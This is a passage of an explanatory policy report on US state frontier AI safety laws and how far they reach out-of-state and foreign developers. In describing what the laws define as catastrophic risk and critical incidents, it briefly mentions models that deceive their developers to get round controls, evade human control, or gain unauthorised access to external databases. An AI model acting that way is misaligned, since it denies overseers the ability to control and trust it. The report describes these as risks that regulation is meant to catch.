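# US state frontier AI laws and their reach over out-of-state and foreign developers

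## State frontier AI laws and the developers they are aimed at

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The laws work mainly through disclosure. A developer must publish how it manages the risk of a catastrophe, describe each new model on release, and report serious incidents to the state. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes the three laws as oversight laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

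Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills that would introduce audits, incident reports and testing before release, but as of late November 2026 none had become law, and the White House was relying largely on voluntary commitments. The main binding American rules for companies that train frontier models are therefore state laws. These companies are based in several countries, and a legislature in California, New York or Illinois can write a rule for all of them, but a company in Seattle, Paris or Hangzhou may not change its practices in response.

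### Frontier models and open weights

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data for general use, so that the same model can write code, summarise a contract or answer questions about chemistry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025) describes frontier models, the top tier of foundation models, as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Frontier models are hard to define in law. A broad definition puts needless rules on fairly harmless models, as Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out, and a narrow one lets dangerous models through. The three states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). This is the total number of operations, including those used in later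 fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the weights scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

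Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an interface for other companies' software. They can refuse customers, monitor for misuse or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own or rented machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. All three statutes define a model weight, but none creates a separate category for open-weight models. They define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which on an ordinary reading includes posting the weights online.

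### Why a state would look beyond its borders

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Fortune (2026) lists a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack as examples.

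That definition applies regardless of where the developer trained the model. A model gives someone in Fresno the same help with a pathogen whether its developer is in San Francisco or Beijing, and an AI agent developed anywhere can disable a Chicago hospital's network. A law that bound only local companies would burden them and leave residents exposed to other developers' mistakes.

States also want information about AI risks. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, California's law first requires companies to produce evidence about these risks because regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long may leave the public unprotected. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm inside their borders. A reporting system that covered only local companies would miss such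 harm from models developed elsewhere.

This reasoning has limits. The laws mainly require documents, and a foreign developer's published framework does not by itself make anyone in Illinois safer. California's legislators were also thinking of their own industry; the statute's first finding is that the state leads the world in AI through its companies and universities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, when he signed the law, on shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". But he was offering the law as a blueprint for other states, not describing it as binding on foreign companies.

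### What the laws require

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

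Each company largely decides what its framework contains, and no statute sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, and is liable to a civil penalty if it does not. CSIS observes that modest state bills like these, which mirror what the industry already does, have become law while heavier ones have failed. The California and New York legislatures likewise found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The laws therefore require fairly little new work from a company that has already published a framework and a good deal from one that has not, which matters for developers outside the group whose practices the laws codified.

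California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came first. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, as shown in the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Each developer must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive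 material, but must describe the redactions and keep the original for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A critical safety incident is theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases.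 On a plain reading, such a break-in must be reported only if someone is hurt, the damage is enormous, or the model was also deceiving its developer.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or gag them by contract, when they take a serious safety concern or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who reported every month. (National Law Review lists an internal channel as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute confines the anonymous one to large developers.)

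SB 53 does not require audits. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025, but removed it before the final text. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent verification organisations and then issued an executive order to speed up their implementation.

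New York's legislature passed an early version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An amending act replaced that text in 2026, so descriptions from 2025 are often out of date. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework and transparency duties closely follow California's but are slightly stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The act has no whistleblower rules and does not require an audit.

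New York added a filing requirement that SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services and pays its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's principal address, its New York offices, its major owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. This requirement looks more like a condition of market entry than any of New York's other duties.

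Illinois went furthest of the three states when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's annual independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the audit nor the framework is required until 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on the premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, but the act does not require it to test the model itself. The developer must publish a summary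 and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The first Illinois duties begin a year sooner, on 1 January 2027. From then, large developers must file a disclosure statement much like New York's and renew it annually. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the whistleblower rules. Incident reports are due to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

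| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
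| Audit | None in SB 53; separate verification bills signed September 2026 | None | Annual and independent, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure filing and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit |

Congress could still remove any of these duties through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can set a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place, or a ceiling, which removes them. SB 53 similarly overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it gives way wherever federal law preempts it. CSIS reports that the Trump administration asked in March 2026 for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. Congress has not passed one.

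### Four groups of developers

Developers fall into four groups according to where they have their headquarters.

- California: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, Meta in Menlo Park.
- Elsewhere in the United States: Microsoft in Redmond, Washington, and Amazon in Seattle.
- Allied countries: Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto.
- China: DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI in Beijing.

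The sorting is rough. Google DeepMind has its main laboratory in London but a Californian parent, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, started in the San Francisco Bay Area but built its main data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Being on the list also does not mean that the laws cover a company, because coverage depends on training compute and revenue. Nor do the laws cover everyone who handles a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under the RAISE Act, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. A New York bank that only runs a Chinese open-weight model therefore has no duties under the act, and any duty would fall on the laboratory in China.

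A state's means of enforcing its AI law depend partly on where the developer is. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices and much of their staff in California, where only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. Microsoft and Amazon, based in the Seattle area, are at least subject to American courts. A developer in Paris may have little in California beyond its customers, and one in Hangzhou may not even have customers there if Californians download its model weights and run them themselves.

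## How a large market can raise standards beyond its borders

A company beyond the reach of a state's courts may still want to sell to customers there. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this incentive can spread strict rules from one jurisdiction to others. He called this the California effect, after California's lead in regulating car emissions.

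### Vogel's California effect

Vogel was answering critics of free trade who predicted that it would lower standards. They argued that governments competing for investment would keep cutting the cost of doing business, and that protections would fall everywhere. The model for this race to the bottom was American company law. A firm can incorporate in any state and trade in all of them, so states loosened their chartering rules to attract revenue from incorporations. Delaware won with rules that favoured management, so scholars call this pattern the Delaware effect.

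*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes the California effect, which starts when a large, rich market sets strict environmental or consumer standards. Foreign firms that want to sell there redesign their products to comply. Having paid for the redesign, they would rather make one product than two, because longer production runs cost less per unit. This gives them a reason to ask their own government for the same rule, especially if their local rivals have never exported and would struggle to meet it. Environmental groups also want the stricter rule. Vogel and Kagan call these coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", an old label for moralists and profiteers who back the same restriction. A Scholars Strategy Network brief on Vogel's later book, *California Greenin'*, describes a similar alliance within California, where businesses and citizens' groups often supported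 environmental policy together.

In Vogel's account, firms changed the law elsewhere by lobbying for it. Many later writers give a simpler explanation, that carmakers built every American car to California's standard because two designs cost more than one, but Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not claim this. The two explanations have different consequences for AI. A developer that applies California's rule to its users in Texas or France with no legal duty to do so creates a de facto effect. The effect is de jure if Texas or France writes the rule into its own law, which then binds developers there whether or not they care about California.

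Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the California effect more likely. The rule governs a product rather than the way a firm makes it. The strict market is large relative to the other one. Compliance costs little compared with the value of access, and the exporters' main market is significantly stricter than their home market.

Most of what the state AI laws require, including safety frameworks, concerns how a company runs itself, so it fits the condition about products badly. Vogel and Kagan quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's observation that nobody can distinguish steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one, so a foreign buyer's market gives the steelmaker no reason to clean up. Similarly, users can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer has a procedure for managing catastrophic risk.

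Rules about production do sometimes spread to other countries, though. Vogel and Kagan recount Sebastian Princen's comparison of two trade disputes. The European Community (the EU's predecessor) restricted fur products over the use of leg-hold traps, which led to stricter policies in Canada and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. Its ban on hormone-treated beef did not change American rules, even though the United States lost an important export market. Princen later attributed the difference to cost, since changing trapping policy was fairly cheap for the Americans and giving up hormones was not. Greenhill and his co-authors found something similar in labour rights, which also concern production. For workers in an exporting country, the labour record of the countries it sold to mattered much more than its overall openness to trade.

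On cost, the AI laws look more like the fur case than the beef case, at least for a developer that already publishes a framework. But Princen added that a government must be able to shut out goods that break its rule, because exporters could otherwise ignore the rule and keep selling. This requirement is harder for the AI laws to meet. California can refuse to register a car, but SB 53 doesn't let it refuse a model in the same way, because a developer needs no approval before release. New York's law comes closer because it makes filing a condition of deployment.

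### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the European Union. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to set rules for the world on its own in many fields, including antitrust, privacy, health and the environment. Market forces lead companies to spread the EU's rules themselves. A Columbia Law School news item about the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, distinguishes this process from treaties, which need other governments' consent, and from sanctions, which need threats.

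Bradford's theory has five conditions, all of which must be met: market size, regulatory capacity, stringent standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. A duty to publish a safety framework meets some of them well and others poorly.

The first requirement is market size. Bradford told Revue Européenne du Droit, a European law journal, that the market must be large and uniform enough to become an "unavoidable trading destination". California's economy produced about $4.1 trillion in 2024, roughly 14 percent of American output. New York produced about $2.3 trillion (8 percent) and Illinois about $1.1 trillion (4 percent). Together, the three states with frontier AI laws make up about a quarter of the American economy. Their share of the American AI market is probably larger. According to Anthropic, California alone accounted for about a quarter of American use of its Claude models in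 2025, and New York for about 9 percent. One company's users are an imperfect guide to the whole market, and usage figures don't show who pays.

An American developer would find it very hard to give up a quarter of its home market. But a developer in Paris or Hangzhou that earns most of its money at home could do without California, although it may still want the state's technology companies as customers. California accounts for less than 4 percent of world output, and the EU's economy is nearly five times as large as the state's.

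Regulatory capacity means having the institutions to write and enforce rules, and Bradford stresses that a government must choose to build them. Enforcing the duty to publish takes little capacity, because anyone can check whether a company has posted its framework on its website. Checking whether the company follows the framework takes technical staff and access to internal records. Illinois will rely on outside auditors for both.

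The standards are strict only compared with most places, which have none. They most burden companies that had not already published a framework, and these may well be foreign. *Social Regulations As Trade Barriers* (Vogel, 1998) notes that some American health, safety and environmental rules burden foreign producers disproportionately, but that this alone does not make a rule protectionist.

Inelastic targets are people or things that cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach. Consumers are the standard example, and capital is the usual contrast. People will not leave California to use a different chatbot, so a developer cannot easily escape a rule on sales there by relocating. It can more easily escape a rule attached to its Californian offices by moving them.

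The remaining condition is non-divisibility, which means that a firm cannot sensibly follow one rule for one market and a different rule for the rest. Publication satisfies this condition almost completely, because people in Nevada or Beijing can read a framework on a website as easily as people in Sacramento. A developer could in theory detect visitors' locations and show the page only to Californians, but this would save it nothing, and a single reader could copy the page for everyone else. The framework's contents are also hard to divide, because they describe work that serves every market. A developer trains a model once, tests it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it anywhere, and protects one set of original weights.

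Other duties in the same laws may change what a developer does for one state without changing anything elsewhere. An incident report filed with a state office in California does not go to regulators in Texas or France, and whistleblower protection can apply only to the employees the state covers.

### What a developer compares

Bradford's conditions can be restated as a choice between costs. A developer with customers in a strict state can comply everywhere, comply only in that state, leave, or stay and ignore the rule. Each option has a yearly cost:

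- G is the cost of complying everywhere.
- S is the cost of complying only for the state's customers, and D is the extra cost of keeping a separate version for them.
- M is the profit that the developer gives up if it leaves the state.
- q is the probability that the developer ends up paying a penalty, and P is the size of the penalty. L covers its other losses from ignoring the rule, such as customers who refuse to buy from a lawbreaker.

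A developer that cares only about money picks the cheapest option:

lowest of: G, S + D, M, qP + L

A de facto effect occurs only if G is lower than all three alternatives. Frankenreiter's article focuses on comparing G with S + D. Uniform compliance is cheaper if the added cost of covering everyone, G − S, is less than the cost of treating customers differently, D. He predicts that smaller firms and firms that earn much of their revenue in the strict jurisdiction will choose uniform compliance more readily than others. The added cost rises with how much business a firm does elsewhere, while much of D may be fixed.

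Firms may also comply everywhere for reasons unrelated to D. Customers elsewhere may pay more for a safer product, or the firm may want a reputation for responsibility. Frankenreiter treats this as voluntary compliance, because the firm gains from it and can reverse it when circumstances change. In the formula, any such gain is subtracted from G.

Suppose a foreign developer earns $40 million a year in profit from Californian customers. The numbers here are invented. California first considers requiring every answer to pass through an additional safety filter, which uses computing power each time. It then considers requiring the developer to publish a safety framework instead. The last column shows the framework rule in a case where the state would struggle to collect a penalty.

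| Yearly cost, $ million (invented) | Filter rule | Framework rule | Framework rule, penalty hard to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere (G) | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Comply only in California (S + D) | 6 + 10 = 16 | Not available | Not available |
| Leave California (M) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stay and ignore the rule (qP + L) | 50% × 60 + 5 = 35 | 50% × 10 + 2 = 7 | 5% × 10 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Cheapest choice | Comply only in California | Comply everywhere | Ignore the rule |

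Under the filter rule, the developer runs the filter only for Californians, so the rule has no effect elsewhere. If a separate version cost $26 million instead of $10 million, complying only in California would cost $32 million, so the developer would run the filter everywhere for $30 million. That is the textbook de facto effect, and it depends entirely on D, the cost of a separate version.

The framework rule has no such middle option, because publishing a framework anywhere means publishing it everywhere. The developer complies in the third column because $3 million is less than $7 million. It doesn't comply in the last column, but the margin is only $500,000. One significant Californian customer that insisted on a lawful supplier could add $1 million to L and reverse the decision.

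The example omits considerations that would change the numbers in the table and that may matter more to some companies than the document's direct cost. A developer may fear that a first framework will commit it to more work later, or that publishing one will reveal something to competitors or to its own government. A company that wants to list its shares in New York may value a clean record at far more than the fine. A state-backed laboratory may not be trying to maximise profit.

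### Market leverage and presence leverage

In the formula, market leverage works through M, the profit a developer loses if it cannot sell in the state. Presence leverage works through q and P, because a state can more easily penalise a company that has staff, offices or money within its reach. Frankenreiter notes that a jurisdiction may be unable to enforce its law against a company with no physical presence or assets there. Inside the United States, one state's court judgments are generally enforceable in the others, so a developer in Seattle gains little by keeping its assets out of California. Judgments against foreign companies are less certain to be enforced abroad, and how much a developer there should expect to pay depends on the law on suing it.

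OpenAI is exposed to both market and presence leverage in California. A European developer with many Californian customers but no office there is exposed mainly through the market. A foreign laboratory that employs researchers in San Francisco but sells nothing in the state would be exposed only through its presence. A company that gives its model weights away and earns no money in the state has an M of zero, so losing the Californian market does not threaten it.

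Market leverage also depends on the exclusion that Princen described. If California can fine a developer but cannot stop it selling, the developer keeps its $40 million whether or not it complies. The pressure to comply is then only qP + L. A large market still adds pressure by raising L, because companies that buy AI services may ask whether a supplier obeys the law, and a developer with many such customers in the state has more to lose. But this pressure is weaker than that of a ban on sale, under which a developer that doesn't comply loses the whole market.

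ICCT's *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017), a briefing from a research group on clean transport, distinguishes rules on manufacturing from rules on a country's vehicle market. Strict rules on factories may lead a carmaker to build abroad and ship the cars back. Rules on the cars people may buy give it no such reason, because they apply wherever the cars are built. Similarly, a state AI law that applied only to developers with local offices would give them a reason to move those offices, while a law that applied to sales in the state would not.

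That reason may not be strong. Vogel and Kagan review a large body of research on environmental rules and find that strictness had little influence on where firms located. They also cite work by Spar and Yoffie, who expect firms to exploit differences between jurisdictions only when their products or main inputs are uniform, the differences are large, and moving involves few sunk or transaction costs. A frontier developer's sunk costs include laboratories and a local workforce. Writing a framework costs little by comparison, so SB 53 alone seems unlikely to drive most AI companies out of San Francisco.

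### Cars

The California effect is named for the state's car emission rules, which rest on an unusual federal arrangement. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, except that California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have. Carmakers therefore faced at most two American standards, and each state that adopted California's gave them more reason to build to the stricter one.

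This history supports the de jure effect better than the de facto one. Under federal law, other states could follow the federal vehicle standards or copy California's, but they could not write their own. Washington could also take back California's power to set separate standards, and in 2025 Congress voted to revoke waivers for several of the state's newer vehicle rules. No federal statute gives California a similar role in AI, so other states are free to copy SB 53, change it or ignore it.

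The pattern appeared abroad too. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, describe how Germany pushed the European Community towards tighter car standards in the 1980s. German voters were worried about acid rain, and German carmakers, which exported heavily to the United States, already knew how to build cleaner cars. Tighter European rules gave them an advantage over some of their rivals. The case is close to a pure example of Vogel's mechanism because exporters and environmentalists were on the same side.

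Perkins and Neumayer then tested whether such accounts hold more generally. They scored up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4 according to which of the EU's successive emission standards each had matched. They also measured how strict the standards were in each country's export markets, giving more weight to markets that bought more of its cars and parts. One analysis compared countries in 2008, and another followed them from 1993 to 2008 to control for differences between countries that stayed constant over time.

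Countries that sold more to strict markets had stricter rules at home. In the 2008 comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in the export measure raised the odds of a standard one step stricter by 90.2 percent. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 66 percent. The export result also held in the analysis over time. Foreign investment in a country's car industry had a smaller association, 44.7 percent on the same measure, which lost significance once Perkins and Neumayer controlled for general openness to trade and investment. It did not appear in the analysis over time, but the investment data for that analysis had many gaps.

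This is good evidence that strict standards spread between trading partners, but weaker evidence about why. Perkins and Neumayer allow that governments may simply copy the countries they trade with or see a chance to make local industry more competitive. They measured laws, so their study addresses the de jure effect but not what companies did where no law required it. It also concerns a physical product with large economies of scale, whereas a Chinese AI developer wouldn't save on production by persuading Beijing to adopt California's disclosure rules.

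California's influence looks weaker outside cars. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) used data on American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role in changes to other states' overall spending on pollution control. Much of that spending goes on factories and power plants, where the rules cover production, so a factory in a neighbouring state can sell to Californians without following California's rules. In *Does California need Delaware?*, Cashore and Stone (2014) found that support in Indonesia, China and the United States for checking the legality of traded wood had so far fitted a Delaware effect, though they thought the checks might lead to stricter standards later.

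### Pork

Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, is a closer parallel to the AI laws because it regulates how producers work outside the state. It bans the sale in California of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. California eats about 13 percent of the country's pork and raises very little of it, so nearly all the farms affected are in other states, such as Iowa and Minnesota. Producers sued, and the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in 2023.

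The producers predicted a de facto effect. They argued that a packer cuts up each pig and sends the pieces to many states, so it would have to demand compliant pigs from all its suppliers. They estimated that compliance would raise production costs by about 9 percent. In practice, the industry found ways to separate the supply. Some producers converted barns for the Californian market and tracked the meat through to the store, while others kept their old barns and sold elsewhere. Covered cuts became more expensive in California relative to the rest of the country, as expected when a market splits.

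Proposition 12 changed farming practices in other states without setting a national standard. It reached farmers with no presence in California because shops there cannot lawfully sell pork that doesn't meet its requirements. An AI developer that sells directly over the internet has no such intermediary, and the state AI laws place their main duties on the developer and none on its customers.

### Privacy

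Privacy law is the closest comparison in the technology industry, but the evidence for a de facto effect there is weak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and commentators took this as proof that online companies had to treat Europeans and Americans alike. Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same.

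He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were American or other non-EU sites popular in the United States. About half of them added at least 10 percent new wording between April and July 2018, around the time the GDPR took effect, while about 6 percent of sites did so over a comparable earlier period. At first glance, this resembles a Brussels effect.

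Frankenreiter also had 150 of the American policies coded by hand for nine GDPR requirements, such as a user's right to have data erased. By October 2018, however, only 10 of the sites (6.7 percent) met more than half of the requirements for American users, while 52 did for European users. Amazon rewrote its European policies and left its American one alone. Pinterest showed everyone the same document but reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Frankenreiter concluded that treating customers differently was usually affordable, and that companies that extended the rights worldwide probably had other motives, such as their public image.

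The study relies on what companies promised, so it could miss changes in how they handled data. Frankenreiter also cautions that separating customers by state may be harder than separating them by country. That difference matters for the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was enacted a month after the GDPR took effect and came into force in 2020. Many observers expected the act to become a national standard by default, and Microsoft said it would extend the act's core rights to all its American customers. The cost of compliance gave other companies a reason to limit those rights to Californians. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the act, reported that an assessment prepared for the state's attorney general put the initial cost at $55 billion. Other legislatures soon considered their own privacy bills, but many of the laws that passed followed Virginia's lighter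 act more closely than California's.

People everywhere could read Pinterest's policy, but only some could use the protection in it. An AI developer could likewise publish one safety framework for all readers but promise some safeguards only for the service it offers in certain places. SB 53 leaves less room for this than privacy law does, because the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, not merely to those it sells to Californians. But the developer still chooses most of the safeguards in the framework. It would be awkward to vary pre-release tests or the security of the original weights by state, but fairly easy to vary filters and monitoring on a hosted service.

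## Which developers the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds to decide which developers their laws cover: 10^26 training operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. The thresholds are the same wherever the company is based. But according to figures that Chinese developers had published by early 2026, their open-weight models used less than a tenth of the compute that triggers the laws. So even if a state could sue a laboratory in Hangzhou, the laboratory might have no duties under that state's law.

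### The definitions, clause by clause

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" but doesn't define "person". New York and Illinois list individuals, companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization" as persons, with no condition about nationality or place of incorporation, so a Chinese company qualifies on the same terms as a Californian one. A foreign government's ministry or military laboratory does not obviously fit either list.

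In California, a company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer even if its next model is small. A company also becomes one on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it cannot wait for the final compute count before it starts complying. Illinois uses the present tense ("trains, or initiates the training"), which might let a company that has stopped training frontier models argue that it is no longer a frontier developer, though the difference probably matters little.

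Most of the duties apply to particular models, so a frontier developer that releases a model below the threshold does not have to produce a transparency report on it.

A frontier model must also be a foundation model, so the laws don't cover a weather-forecasting system trained only on atmospheric data, no matter how much compute its training used. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so sending a model to outside testers doesn't trigger the report. Illinois extends this exception to research.

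### What link to the state the laws require

SB 53 has no territorial clause. Its definitions, duties and penalty provision do not mention developing, selling or operating a model in California. Read literally, they cover a company that trains a frontier model in Hangzhou and offers it only to customers in China.

An earlier California law on documenting training data covers only generative AI systems that developers make publicly available to Californians. SB 53 does not contain this limit. A developer could argue that the omission was an oversight that a court should correct. The state could reply that the legislature had used the limit before and left it out of SB 53 on purpose.

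When a statute leaves such a gap, California courts presume that it does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature's intention to reach that far is clear from the statute's language or can reasonably be inferred from its purpose, subject matter or history. The leading modern case is the California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, a software company then based in California, for unpaid overtime. They had worked mostly in other states but had done some of their work in California.

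The court treated the instructors' claims differently depending on where they did the work. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's overtime rules applied to the full days and weeks that the instructors worked in California, even though they lived elsewhere. They could also bring those claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which gave them longer to sue. But they could not use that law to recover overtime for work in other states when the only link to California was Oracle's decision there to classify them as exempt from overtime. Gibson Dunn (2011) notes that the court found nothing in that law's wording or history to suggest that legislators meant it to apply outside California, and so applied the presumption in full.

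For SB 53, the equivalent of a day's work in California is probably developing or deploying a model there. If a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model past the threshold and sells access to a company in San Jose, it has made the model available to a third party in California, and a court could require it to publish a transparency report without applying the statute extraterritorially. If the laboratory sells only in China, the presumption should prevent SB 53 from applying. A small San Francisco office where a manager approves the Chinese release may not change the result, because making the decision in California was not enough in *Sullivan*.

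A harder case is a laboratory that sells one frontier model in California and uses another only inside its offices in China. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state. The presumption against extraterritoriality might block these duties for the second model but not the act's duties for the first. California could answer that a model that escapes its developer's control in Hangzhou can cause damage in Los Angeles, that the act is meant to manage such risks, and that its text requires courts to construe it liberally. That argument is better than the instructors' argument about overtime in other states. But a court would still have to infer from a general purpose what legislators could have written in a few words, and it seems more likely to require some development or deployment in California.

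The final New York act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's published text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such provision and that the provision could help New York defend its act against a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce.

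This limit still gives the state fairly broad reach. It concerns the model's location, so the developer may be anywhere. "In part" would cover a training run that used one data centre near Buffalo among several elsewhere. The act defines "deploy" but not "operating". A model that a customer runs on a server in Manhattan is arguably operating in New York even if its developer has never sold anything there.

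New York's filing requirement, codified in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), applies only if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. A customer's use of a model could therefore bring the model within the act without requiring the developer to file a disclosure statement, unless the developer's original release also counts as deployment in New York. The act's academic research exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State, so a university in Massachusetts or Beijing that trained a frontier model would not be exempt.

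Illinois copied New York's filing requirement but not its general limit. In the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the words "in whole or in part in this State" appear only in the section on disclosure statements. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports, like SB 53, have no territorial wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes in-state development, deployment or operation as a condition of being covered by the act. The text doesn't support that condition for every duty, but Illinois courts may still limit the other duties to in-state activity. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Supreme Court of Illinois applied a similar presumption against extraterritorial reach to the state's consumer fraud act and required the relevant events to occur primarily and substantially in Illinois.

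These differences matter for a developer that has no customers in the three states, or whose models arrive there through someone else, but probably not for one that sells openly to customers in all three. Whether a statute covers a developer is also a separate question from whether a court has power over that developer.

### How to count the compute

A developer first has to know whether it has a frontier model. The three statutes count both integer and floating-point operations, whatever their precision, so training with the low-precision arithmetic that newer chips support doesn't lower the count. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

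A standard approximation gives the compute of the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

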